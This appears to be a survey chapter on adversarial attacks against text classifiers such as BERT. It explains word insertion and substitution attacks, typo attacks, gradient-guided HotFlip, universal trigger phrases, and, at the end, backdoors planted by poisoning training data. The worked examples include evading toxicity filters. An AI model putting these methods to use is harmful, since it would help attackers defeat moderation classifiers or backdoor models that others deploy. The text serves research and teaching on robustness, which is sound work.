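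Samanta and Mehta (2017), in *Towards Crafting Text Adversarial Samples*, tried to reproduce the method from an early version of the paper and complained that it did not explain its rules of thumb clearly. Their reconstruction lowered a network's accuracy on IMDB reviews only from 74.53% to 74.13%. The small drop probably reflects the lack of a human attacker more than the network's robustness, since the public code they knew of mostly replaced words with synonyms and typos.

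Their own program works without human help. It goes through the words of a review, starting with those that contribute most to the label, and looks for a candidate word that would lower the probability of that label. If the word in the review is an adjective and the candidate is an adverb, the program inserts the adverb before the adjective, so "a meaningful whole" becomes "a greatly meaningful whole". In most other cases, it replaces the word with the candidate.

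Besides synonyms and typos, the program's candidates include words whose usual sentiment is reversed in the film's genre. "Hilarious" is praise in most reviews but a complaint in a review of a horror film. A classifier that ignores genre will count it as praise in both. The attack reduced the network's accuracy to 32.55% with these words among the candidates and to 57.31% without them. Samanta and Mehta don't say how much of the reduction was due to insertions. Some edits also changed the meaning for human readers, as when "a real winner" became "a real whiner" in a favourable review.

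### Letting a language model choose the word

Developers trained BERT partly by hiding words in text and having it predict them. A model trained this way, called a masked language model, assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary for a blank in a text. An attacker can add a blank to any sentence and use the model to list words that fit.

Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, built an attack on this idea. It first ranks the words in the text by importance to the classifier, then works down the ranking:

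1. It adds a blank immediately to the left or right of the word.
2. BERT proposes the 50 likeliest words for the blank.
3. The attack discards very common words and, for sentiment tasks, antonyms. It also discards any word that lowers an automatic similarity score between the old and new sentences below 0.8, where 1 means identical.
4. If any remaining word changes the label, the attack chooses the one that keeps the sentences most similar. Otherwise, it inserts the word that most reduces the probability of the correct label and moves on to the next word in the ranking.

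A second version replaces words instead of adding them, and a third can do either at each position. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested them on a BERT classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the four datasets with at least 500 test texts.

| Dataset | Average length | No attack | Replacement only | Insertion only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews) | 20 words | 85.28% | 44.05% | 32.05% | 20.34% |
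| MPQA (short expressions of opinion) | 3 words | 90.66% | 43.87% | 33.49% | 24.53% |
| Subj (subjective or objective sentences) | 23 words | 97.0% | 77.2% | 74.6% | 64.0% |
| TREC (six types of question) | 8 words | 97.6% | 37.2% | 32.2% | 23.6% |

Insertion did more damage than replacement on all four, and combining them did more than either alone. By the formula given earlier, insertion succeeded on 62% of the MR reviews that the classifier had labeled correctly, and replacement on 48%. Against two older word-level networks, insertion and replacement were often about equally effective.

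These edits can be large. The attack can insert a word beside every word of the original, and even one insertion is a large change to a three-word expression. On TREC, the classifiers resisted the attack fairly well when it could change at most 20% of the text. The attack reached its full strength at 40% to 50%, or three or four changes to a question of about eight words.

One successful example also casts doubt on the idea that inserted words work by adding evidence for another class. When "This film offers many delights and surprises" becomes "This lovely film platform offers many pleasant delights and surprises", the classifier changes its answer from positive to negative, even though two of the three new words are compliments. "Platform" may be typical of negative reviews, or the unusual combination of words may have affected the classifier in some other way. A word's effect in BERT depends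 on the rest of the sentence, so an attacker can't look it up in advance and has to test it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack*, introduced CLARE, a related attack that can replace a word, insert one, or merge two adjacent words into one. BAE chooses a position before generating candidate words for it, whereas CLARE finds the most damaging word for each kind of edit at each position. It then keeps the best edit per position and applies these edits in order of their effect until the label changes. The candidate words come from a smaller version of RoBERTa and must be probable in context and close to the original in meaning, by an automatic measure.

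CLARE succeeded on 79.1% of the texts against a BERT classifier on AG News and changed 6.1% of the tokens. When Li and colleagues tested each kind of edit separately, insertion succeeded on 68.1% of the texts, replacement on 66.7% and merging on 47.2%. Insertions introduced 0.23 grammatical errors per text, compared with 0.10 for replacements. An AG News item averages 46 words, so an attack that used only insertions typically added about three words.

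Attacks succeed less often when their edits have to read naturally. When Li and colleagues dropped the requirement that a new word be probable in context, the success rate rose to 95.7%. The perplexity of the edited texts, a measure of how improbable they are under a language model, almost doubled from 86.0 to 162.8. A classifier's resistance to fluent edits is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to an attacker who doesn't care how the text reads.

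About 48% of CLARE's insertions on AG News went into noun phrases. For example, in an item about the resignation of the US government's cybersecurity chief, the model generated "technology", "defense", "intelligence", "program" and "project" to fill a blank between "cybersecurity" and "chief". Li and colleagues suggest that topic classifiers rely heavily on a few characteristic nouns. This would fit the earlier results with "historic" and "company", which are also ordinary words typical of one class.

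An inserted word can fit naturally into a sentence and still change what the sentence claims. In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, CLARE changed "nothing happened" to "nothing unexpected happened", which allows for something expected to have happened.

Researchers still use these attacks. *destroR* (2025), which tests Bangla text classifiers, lists BAE as one of two standard baselines for black-box attacks on words. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) finds that edits guided by a masked language model can also mislead search systems, generative language models and the reward models that score answers during training. These edits were much more readable than ones guided by gradients.

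### How much one word can do

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, found that many of the texts produced by existing attacks differed from the original in only one word. These made up 38.6% of CLARE's successful attacks on AG News and 66.2% on MR. The same words also kept recurring. For example, inserting "online" repeatedly changed the classification of business news to technology news.

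To study this, they defined the single-word flip capability κ(*w*) for each word *w* in the classifier's vocabulary. It is the share of correctly classified training texts that *w* can flip. A word can flip a text if substituting it for at least one of the text's words, one at a time, changes the classifier's label.

A second measure, ρ, describes the classifier as a whole. It is the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which the word cannot flip the text from any position. Since κ(*w*) is the share of texts that *w* can flip, averaging κ over the vocabulary *V* gives the share of all pairs that flip, and ρ is the rest:

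ρ = 1 − (1/|*V*|) × Σ κ(*w*), with the sum running over every word *w* in *V*.

Suppose an invented news classifier has a vocabulary of only three words and labels four items correctly.

| Item | "online" | "goal" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First business item | flips | no effect | no effect |
| Second business item | flips | flips | no effect |
| World news item | no effect | no effect | no effect |
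| Sports item | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| κ | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The three κ values average 25%, so ρ is 75%, which matches the nine of twelve pairs that have no effect. An attacker who can choose among the three words succeeds on two of the four items, or 50%. A classifier can therefore have a high ρ and still be easy to attack, because the attacker needs only one word that works for each text.

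With a real vocabulary the difference becomes much larger. BERT's has about 30,000 entries, and an AG News item in these experiments has 43 words on average, so checking one item completely means classifying about 1.3 million edited versions. Xu and colleagues did this by brute force, which took 197 hours on a graphics processor for AG News and 115 for MR. They obtained these results for a BERT classifier:

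| | AG News | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Share of texts that 95% of the vocabulary can flip | at least 6.5% | at least 12.4% |
| Share of texts that the top 0.1% of the vocabulary can flip | up to 38.7% | up to 49.4% |
| ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |

A ρ of 90.9% means that about 2,700 words (9.1% of 30,000) would each change the classification of an average news item if inserted at the right position. For an average film review, the number is about 4,900.

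In the MIT News article *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text*, Chandler (2025) reports that the top 0.1% of words could account for almost half of all changed labels in some applications. The paper instead claims that a word in this group can flip up to 49.4% of the film reviews. Since nearly every word in the vocabulary can flip some texts, the 30 or so words in this group cannot account for half of the changed labels.

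κ measures replacement, and it takes no account of fluency or meaning. If *w* is "bad" and it replaces "good", the classifier is right to change its answer, but the text still counts towards κ. Nor does the measure cover the example of "online", which was an insertion.

Replacing a word also removes the evidence the old word gave, as well as adding the evidence of the new one. If a review's label depends on the word "dreadful", deleting it may be enough to change the label, and almost any replacement will seem to have flipped the text. This may be why 95% of the vocabulary can flip at least 6.5% of the news items, even if most of those words are harmless. The difference between 6.5% and 38.7% is better evidence that particular words push a text towards another class.

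### Attacks with fifty words

Xu and colleagues used the measure to build an attack that has to produce a plausible text. It takes the 50 words with the highest κ and tries each one in every position of the target text. For an average AG News item, this gives 2,150 candidates instead of 1.3 million. The attack tests candidates until it has found 50 that change the label or has none left to test, then chooses the label-changing candidate that best combines similarity to the original with fluency. An attack counts as successful only if the similarity score is above 0.8.

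Against BERT, these single-word attacks succeeded on 82.7% of the correctly classified AG News items and 93.5% of the correctly classified MR reviews. They therefore reduced its accuracy from 93.7% to about 16% on AG News and from 87.7% to about 6% on MR. The attacks also succeeded on 82.1% of SST-2 sentences and 92.1% of texts in a hate-speech collection.

CLARE, which may change several words, had similar success rates of 84.4% on AG News and 90.0% on MR. The rates drop to about 33% and 60% if only its single-word successes count. By these figures, CLARE missed a one-word change that would have worked in about half of the AG News items and a third of the MR reviews, if not more. A search that starts afresh with each text cannot use information about which words have worked on thousands of others.

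Estimating κ requires the classifier's gradients, so an outsider who can only submit texts could not compile the list this way. Xu and colleagues point out that an insider could compute the list and leak it, and others could then use it without access to the model's parameters. Chandler's example of a system where this would matter is a classifier that a bank uses to check that none of its chatbot's replies could pass for financial advice.

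## How an attacker finds the edit that works

An attacker has to choose where to edit a text and what to put there. With several edits, there are far too many combinations to try them all. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) counts the possibilities for an attack that may replace any word. If a text has *W* words and each has *T* possible replacements, there are (*T* + 1)^*W* − 1 altered texts, because each word can also stay as it is. A 20-word review with five replacements per word has about 3.7 quadrillion altered versions.

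Most attacks therefore make the two choices one after the other, first estimating how much each word contributes to the label, then trying a few edits on the words that contribute most. The attack built on κ instead starts with 50 promising words and looks for a place to put one. How an attacker estimates a word's contribution depends on what the classifier reveals.

### Hiding one word at a time

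An attacker who sees only the classifier's scores can hide a word and measure how far the score falls. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* applies this method to a 70-word description of the television series *Edward & Mrs. Simpson*, submitting 70 versions to the character-level network, each with one word replaced by spaces.

| Hidden word | Probability of "Film" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
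| None | 95.5% | |
| "Edward" (at the start) | 98.2% | +2.7 |
| "British" | 68.6% | −26.9 |
| "television" | 53.3% | −42.2 |

They replaced the word with as many spaces as it had letters, so that the rest of the text stayed in place. This network can be sensitive to a text's layout as well as its wording.

An attacker sometimes can't change the most important word because readers need it to understand what the text is about. In one example, the attackers kept "television" for this reason and deleted "British", which readers didn't need. The deletion lowered the probability of "Film" to 60.5%, which was not enough to change the label.

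The attackers also hid words to find those typical of each class, a task they had previously done with gradients. They lost very little by working without gradients. For a collection of product reviews, the two methods agreed on seven of the top ten words for positive reviews and eight of the top ten for negative ones. For DBpedia, hiding words took 107 hours, compared with 116 for gradients.

### DeepWordBug and TextBugger

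DeepWordBug, the attack from *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, automates the whole process. It offers four ways to score a word. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", they work as follows:

- The replace-1 score is the classifier's score for the whole sentence minus its score when an unknown word stands in for "favorite".
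- The head score is the score for "This is definitely my favorite" minus the score for "This is definitely my".
- The tail score is the score for "favorite restaurant" minus the score for "restaurant".
- The combined score adds the head score to a weighted tail score.

The number of queries grows in proportion to the length of the text. DeepWordBug then makes random typos in the highest-scoring words until it reaches a limit on the number of character edits. It doesn't check between edits whether the label has changed.

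The table shows the accuracy of two networks on DBpedia after up to 30 character edits per text. For the character-level network, the attack scores and replaces single characters instead of words.

| How the attack chose what to edit | Word-level LSTM | Character-level network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| At random | 95.2% | 95.8% |
| By gradient | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| Replace-1 score | 28.8% | 74.9% |
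| Head score | 56.4% | 95.7% |
| Tail score | 28.5% | 88.2% |
| Combined score | 25.3% | 88.8% |

Thirty edits is a generous limit, since a DBpedia text averages about 54 words and more than half could end up misspelled. Yet random edits lowered the word-level network's accuracy by only 3.5 points, so nearly all the damage came from choosing the right words.

The replace-1 score worked better than the gradient, even though the gradient requires access to the model. The paper suggests that gradients are a poor measure of importance. Another likely reason is that the replace-1 score measures almost exactly how a misspelling affects a word-level model, whereas a gradient can be very inaccurate for such a large change.

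Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TEXTBUGGER*, made two main changes. Their attack looks for important sentences before it looks for important words, and it compares several edits instead of making a random one:

1. It submits each sentence separately, discards those that do not get the original label, and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence.
2. In the top sentence, it deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the score falls.
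3. For each word in that order, it generates five variants and keeps the one that lowers the score most. For "foolish", these might be "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" and "silly".
4. It stops when the label changes, and gives up if an automatic measure of similarity to the original text falls to 0.8. If it runs out of words, it moves on to the next sentence.

Li, Ji and colleagues compared the two attacks on IMDB reviews, using commercial sentiment services that returned confidence scores. DeepWordBug changed 10% of the words in every case.

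| Service | DeepWordBug: success | DeepWordBug: time per text | TextBugger: success | TextBugger: time per text | TextBugger: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6% | 267 s | 70.1% | 33 s | 1.9% |
| IBM Watson | 34.5% | 691 s | 97.1% | 99 s | 8.6% |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3% | 182 s | 100% | 23 s | 5.7% |
| Amazon AWS | 68.1% | 44 s | 100% | 5 s | 1.2% |

These results are from 2018, and the companies told the researchers they would fix the problem in their next versions. The time per text is only a rough guide to the number of queries, but it suggests that TextBugger needed far fewer. Ranking sentences first helps with long reviews, because the attack doesn't have to test words in sentences it never reaches.

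The comparison between TextBugger and DeepWordBug doesn't show which change mattered most. Li, Ji and colleagues think choosing the best variant explains why TextBugger needed to change fewer words. But TextBugger could also replace a word with one of similar meaning, which DeepWordBug could not. Yoo and colleagues criticise this practice of changing the search method and the permitted edits together, because a higher success rate may then come from either.

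*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which also ranks words by deleting them. If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score. It then tries synonyms for each word, starting with the highest-ranked. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 12.5%, with an average of 357 queries per text. The texts average 43 words, so ranking takes about 43 of those queries and testing synonyms takes the rest.

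### When the attacker sees only the label

None of these rankings works if the classifier returns only a label. In the *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* example, even hiding "television" left "Film" as the most probable class. An attacker who could see only labels would have seen "Film" 70 times and learned nothing about which word mattered.

A common solution is to make large changes first, replacing words until the label is wrong, and then work back towards the original text, undoing or softening changes as long as the label stays wrong. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) credits Maheshwary and colleagues with the first label-only attack on text. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly varies and recombines the best ones. But in 2005 Lowd and Meek had already considered a spammer under the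 same restriction, who could see only which test messages got through.

Later attacks try to use fewer queries. *SEP-Attack* (2026) describes LeapAttack as using random sampling to estimate the boundary between two classes, then gradually moving the altered text closer to it. Such attacks still need many queries. *PivotAttack* calls this approach "outside-in" and works "inside-out" instead, starting from the original text and looking for groups of words that keep the label from changing. *LBA* (2026) brings back a form of ranking by counting how often each position has figured in the label-changing texts found so far and sampling the positions with the highest counts more often.

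According to *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, all existing label-only attacks replace words with synonyms. We can therefore learn little from them about how many queries an attacker would need to find a misspelling that works.

### Ranking every letter with one gradient

An attacker with white-box access can estimate the effect of every possible letter change at once. HotFlip, the attack by Ebrahimi and colleagues that turned "mood" into "mooP", uses this idea.

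Let *J* be the loss, the measure of the model's error on the correct label. As in the "flim" example, replacing character *a* with character *b* lowers the entry for *a* from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for *b* from 0 to 1, which gives the estimate

change in *J* ≈ ∂*J*/∂*x*(*b*) − ∂*J*/∂*x*(*a*).

The gradients come from a backward pass, a calculation that runs through the network from its output to its input. One pass gives the gradient for every entry at every position, including entries for letters that are not in the text. After one forward pass and one backward pass, the attacker can rank every possible replacement by simple subtraction.

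Suppose the attacker considers three replacements for the last letter of "mood", and the gradient for the current letter, "d", is −0.2. The numbers are invented.

| New letter | Result | Gradient for the new letter | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | moon | +1.5 | 1.5 − (−0.2) = +1.7 |
| P | mooP | +1.1 | 1.1 − (−0.2) = +1.3 |
| k | mook | −0.5 | −0.5 − (−0.2) = −0.3 |

"Moon" has the highest estimate, but HotFlip excludes it because a real word is more likely to change the meaning, so the attacker chooses "mooP". "Mook" should make the classifier slightly more confident in the correct label.

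Subtracting the old letter's gradient doesn't affect the order of candidates for the same position, but it matters when comparing positions. Suppose the best new letter for the first "o" has a gradient of +1.6 and the "o" itself has +0.9, so the estimated change is only +0.7. "mooP" is still the better choice, even though 1.6 is larger than 1.1.

In the real example, the probability of "world" fell from 57% to at most 5%. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, it rose from 0.56 to at least 3.0. In another news item, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" changed the classifier's prediction from 75% "world" to 94% "business".

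The effects of insertions and deletions are harder to estimate because these edits shift all the later letters in the word. HotFlip treats each edit as a series of replacements, adds up their estimated effects, and divides the total by √(2*N*), where *N* is the number of replacements. Without this division, an insertion near the start of a long word could score highly only because it changes many letters.

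The same formula works for word-level models if the entries stand for words instead of characters. An attacker can also combine the gradients from many texts to look for a word that fools the classifier on all of them.

### Choosing several edits

An attacker often needs more than one edit, and the best single edit may not be part of the best pair. Suppose edits A, B and C raise the loss by 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 on their own. Pairing A with either B or C raises it by 1.2 in total, while pairing B with C raises it by 2.0. A greedy search makes the best edit available at each step, so it chooses A first and ends at 1.2. A beam search keeps several of the best texts at each step, and the number it keeps is called the beam width. With a width of two, it keeps both A and B after the first step, then finds the pair B and C by extending B.

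HotFlip recomputes the gradients after each edit, since one edit can change the effect of the next. It scores a series of edits by adding up the estimated changes. With *r* edits and a beam width of *b*, this takes O(*br*) forward passes and as many backward passes. Without gradients, the same search would have to test every character of the alphabet *V* at each of the text's *L* positions, for every text in the beam and at every step, which takes O(*brL*|*V*|) queries. For a 200-character text, 20 edits, a beam width of 10 and an alphabet of 70 characters, HotFlip takes roughly 200 passes in each direction, while the search without gradients takes roughly 2.8 million queries.

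Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a tenth of the AG News test set, using a beam width of 10 and letting it change at most 10% of a text's characters. An attack counted as successful if the classifier's confidence in the wrong label reached a threshold, which they varied. Even with a threshold of 0.9, HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the texts. With a threshold of 0.5, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a 200-character text. Greedy search was less effective than beam search, especially at high thresholds. About 80% of HotFlip's edits were replacements, and deletions were twice as common as insertions among the rest.

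The gradient gives only an estimate, which may be wrong, as Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) point out in *White-to-Black*. Their variant, HotFlip+, uses gradients to shortlist candidate edits, then runs the model on them to see which works best. They counted how many letters each method had to replace before a character-level classifier stopped labelling a toxic comment as toxic.

| Method | Average number of replacements | Average without the hardest 15% or so of comments |
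|---|---|---|
| Random letters in random places | 56.0 | 24.57 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 |
| HotFlip, beam width 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 |
| HotFlip, beam width 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 |
| HotFlip+, beam width 3 | 3.2 | 1.66 |

Most comments in the hardest group repeat the same profanities many times. For the other comments, greedy search does almost as well as beam search, so a wide beam helps mainly when a text needs many edits. HotFlip+ needs the fewest edits, but it takes nearly three times as long per attack as HotFlip with a beam width of 10.

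An attacker who can't see a classifier's gradients can use those of a substitute model. Gil and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the choices that HotFlip+, a gradient-based attack, made on their own toxicity classifier, then used it to alter 136 toxic comments. Although they never queried the toxicity service Perspective during the search, its average score for the comments fell from 0.9 to 0.67, and 42% of them lost the label "toxic", with an average of five letters replaced.

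Edits developed against one model and then tried on another usually work less well than direct attacks. Li, Ji and colleagues altered film reviews to fool their own models, then submitted the reviews to five outside systems, where 14.5% to 39.5% succeeded. TextBugger succeeded 65.5% to 100% of the time when it queried the same systems directly.

### The price of a better search

Yoo and colleagues compared search methods while keeping the permitted edits the same. All the attacks in the table replaced words in Yelp reviews to fool a BERT classifier. One set of tests used replacement words with similar embeddings, and the other used words from HowNet, a database of word meanings, under looser rules.

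| Search method | Similar embeddings: success | Queries | HowNet: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Words ranked by gradient | 33.2% | 55 | 77.6% | 189 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 91.9% | 364 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam width 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

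Particle swarm search keeps 60 altered texts and repeatedly mixes them with the best ones found so far. It achieves the highest success rates but needs more than 100 times as many queries as ranking words by deletion. Ranking words once takes a number of queries proportional to the length of the text. Greedy and beam search test all the remaining words again after every edit, so the number of queries grows with the square of the length. Yoo and colleagues recommend ranking for long texts or when time is short, and beam or particle swarm search otherwise.

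Attacking words in a random order still works fairly well here, whereas random edits did almost nothing in the DeepWordBug experiments, because these attacks still choose the best replacement for each word. A good replacement can partly make up for a poor choice of which word to change. The set of permitted edits mattered more than either choice, since every search method succeeded at least twice as often with HowNet.

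### When a search fails

An edit that fools the classifier may exist even when an attack fails to find one, because most searches test only a tiny fraction of the possible edits.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran several attacks on the same BERT classifier for AG News. TextBugger changed 50.9% of the classifier's correct answers, DeepWordBug changed 60.5%, and Charmer changed 98.5%. Someone who had tested the classifier with TextBugger alone might have wrongly concluded that about half of its correct answers were safe.

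Charmer succeeded with fewer character edits, averaging 3.7 compared with 11.8 for DeepWordBug and 19.8 for TextBugger. To find the sensitive positions, it puts a space at each position in the text in turn and measures how much the loss changes. It then tries every character at the most sensitive positions, makes the best edit, and ranks all the positions again. TextBugger and DeepWordBug rank the words only once and consider only a few typos for each.

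DeepWordBug also did better than TextBugger this time, the reverse of their order against the commercial services, so a ranking of attacks on one classifier may not hold for another. One possible reason for the reversal is that TextBugger stops when a text becomes too different from the original, while DeepWordBug has no such rule.

An attack can also fail because the rules allow very few candidate edits. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to Kim's word-level network, they allowed only replacements with very similar embeddings and the same part of speech. With one or two replacements, they could make the network misclassify only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. This result is little evidence of how well the same network would classify text containing a misspelling or an inserted word.

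An attacker can sometimes test every possible single edit to a text. One of the longest AG News items has about 47,000 of them, and if none changes the label, the classifier is 1-robust at that text. But there are about a billion ways to combine two of these edits. For larger numbers of edits, ruling out a successful attack requires a mathematical proof that covers every combination.

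## Trigger words that work on any text

The searches described so far look for an edit to one text and start again for the next. Some attackers instead want a trigger, a fixed word or phrase that changes the label of almost any text they add it to. Researchers use the term for two different things. A universal trigger exploits what a model learned from ordinary data, so the attacker has to find it. A planted trigger works because someone tampered with the training data or the model's weights (its parameters), so the attacker can choose the word in advance.

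### Searching for one phrase

The best-known method for finding universal triggers comes from Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. The attacker picks a wrong label *ỹ* and looks for the trigger *a* that minimises

the average of *L*(*ỹ*, *f*(*a*; *t*)) over many texts *t*,

where *a*; *t* is the text with the trigger in front of it. *L* is the loss measured against the wrong label, so a low value means the classifier is confident in that label. Since the loss can't fall below zero, a huge effect on one text can't make up for failure on the others.

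The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a length, say three words, and put "the the the" in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each trigger word's embedding, averaged over the batch.
3. For each position, use the gradient to estimate how much every word in the vocabulary would change the loss there.
4. Test the most promising words on the batch, keep the best, and repeat with new batches.

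HotFlip's estimate of the change in loss, applied to embeddings, is (*e′* − *e*) · *g*, where *e* is the current word's embedding, *e′* is the new word's and *g* is the average gradient. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. In an invented example with two-number embeddings, "the" is (0.1, 0.2) and the gradient is (2, −1).

| Candidate | Embedding | Difference from "the" | Estimated change in loss |
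|---|---|---|---|
| zoning | (−0.4, 0.6) | (−0.5, +0.4) | −1.0 − 0.4 = −1.4 |
| garden | (0.3, 0.5) | (+0.2, +0.3) | +0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 |

"Zoning" should lower the loss, so it replaces "the". Scoring the whole vocabulary this way takes less computation than running the classifier once.

### Three words against a sentiment classifier

Wallace and colleagues attacked two LSTM classifiers trained on the two-class version of SST. The first used ordinary word embeddings. For this one they searched for whole words and excluded sentiment words, because otherwise the search would return triggers such as "amazing". The second used ELMo, a network that computes each word's vector from its characters and its context. For this one they searched for a single "word" of four characters.

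| Classifier | Trigger | Reviews attacked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | zoning tapping fiennes | Positive | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Word embeddings | comedy comedy blutarsky | Negative | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| ELMo | u^{b | Positive | 89.1% | 51.5% |
| ELMo | m&s~ | Negative | 90.1% | 52.2% |

Longer triggers are more effective. On positive reviews, the best single word reduced the first classifier's accuracy to 46%, and the best ten-word sequence to 13%.

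An attack that adapts to each text, such as the one Xu and colleagues built on κ, does better with a single word, but it may require submitting hundreds of versions of every review. A universal trigger is found in advance, so someone who has never seen the classifier can paste the phrase in front of a review and submit it once.

### Do triggers transfer to other models?

As with HotFlip, the gradients can come from a substitute model. Wallace and colleagues tested this on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They used the gradients of two models to choose one word to put in front of the second sentence, then tested it on a third model. The table gives the average fall in accuracy over the five best words for each label.

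| Correct label | First model (ESIM) | Second model (DA) | Third model (DA with ELMo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 88.7 points | 89.0 points | 90.3 points |
| Neutral | 80.9 points | 63.7 points | 64.1 points |
| Contradiction | 8.0 points | 18.2 points | 19.4 points |

Putting "nobody" in front cut the third model's accuracy on entailment pairs from 90.88% to 0.50%. This is a fairly easy test of transfer, though, because the third model has the same architecture as the second apart from its embeddings, and all three were trained on the same dataset.

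The small effect on contradictions probably shows a limit of the method. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words. A fixed trigger can't increase that overlap, because the words it would have to repeat differ from pair to pair.

### Phrases that sound more natural

The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" is easy to spot because its words have an average frequency of only 14 in SST, compared with 6,700 for the words of ordinary reviews. Song, Yu and colleagues report these figures in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), where they looked for triggers that read more like English.

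Their method uses a text generator, already trained on a large collection of English sentences, to turn a list of random numbers into a phrase. The attackers use the classifier's gradients to adjust these numbers rather than the words themselves. They keep the numbers within a set distance of their starting values, because the generator produces worse English when its input is unusual. They repeat this from 256 starting points and choose the phrase with the best combination of attack strength and fluency, which they measure with the language model GPT-2.

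They compared their triggers with triggers from Wallace's method on another LSTM trained on SST. The last column shows the results of a much simpler attack, which generated 256 random word sequences and kept the most damaging one.

| Reviews | Trigger length | No trigger | Natural phrase | Wallace's method | Best of 256 random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3 words | 89.0% | 43.0% | 18.9% | 49.2% |
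| Positive | 8 words | 89.0% | 27.0% | 15.5% | 41.6% |
| Negative | 3 words | 82.6% | 20.0% | 9.1% | 32.8% |
| Negative | 8 words | 82.6% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 20.1% |

Natural-sounding triggers are therefore between 6 and 24 points less effective. The three-word phrase for negative reviews is "combined energy efficiency", which could pass for part of a business report. For the same reviews, Wallace's method returned "vividly riveting soar", which sounds much like praise even though the attackers had again excluded a list of sentiment words. The longer natural phrases, such as "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents", are less convincing.

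An attacker without access to gradients could cut accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 32.8% by trying 256 random three-word sequences. Song and colleagues call the success of random sequences limited, and gradients clearly help, but harmful phrases can't be very rare if such a short search finds one.

The natural triggers were modestly harder for software to detect than the others, and the difference was larger for people. One online grammar checker found errors in 12.5% of the words in the natural triggers and 15.6% of those in the others, and a second found them in 21.9% and 28.1%. When crowd workers saw two triggers side by side, 78% thought the natural one more natural, and 61% did when both came with a review attached. But when workers judged single texts, they rated only 44% of those with a natural trigger as natural, compared with 23% for Wallace's method and 83% for unaltered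 text.

In these experiments, triggers also transferred between sentiment classifiers, though unevenly. Triggers made for the LSTM lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. Triggers made on SST lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on IMDB by 29 and 18 points. Work on readable triggers has continued, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) also aims to replace irregular sequences with sensible ones.

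Some universal triggers succeed by changing what the text says. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports triggers that lowered a fact-checking model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.264. Many of them also reversed the meaning of the claim. Effective triggers were much harder to find when the claim had to keep its meaning.

### Planting a trigger in the training data

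An attacker who can influence training doesn't have to search for a trigger word. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) defines the aim as a tampered model that gives the correct label *y* for an ordinary text *x*, but the attacker's label *ŷ* for the same text with the trigger in it. Researchers call this a backdoor. Attackers usually create one by adding altered examples to a training set, which someone else may then download and use without knowing it was altered.

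*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses a standard method in which the attacker inserts the trigger into 10% of the training texts outside the target class and changes their labels to the target class. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which the attacker inserts "James Bond" into a positive text and labels it negative.

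The effect is easiest to calculate for a naive Bayes classifier. Suppose an invented training set has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative reviews. The attacker inserts the string "cf" into 500 of the positive ones and relabels them, so the set now has 4,500 positive and 5,500 negative reviews. "Cf" occurs in 500 of the negative reviews and in none of the positive ones. Adding one to each count, a common way to avoid dividing by zero, gives

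weight of "cf" ≈ ln(501/5,502) − ln(1/4,502) ≈ 6.0 towards "negative".

In the invented film-review classifier, "Charming and funny, if slow" had a score of 0.8. Adding "cf", which has a weight of −6.0, lowers the score to −5.2 and the probability of "positive" from 69% to under 1%. The classifier gives "cf" this weight because it was the most reliable sign of a negative review in its training data.

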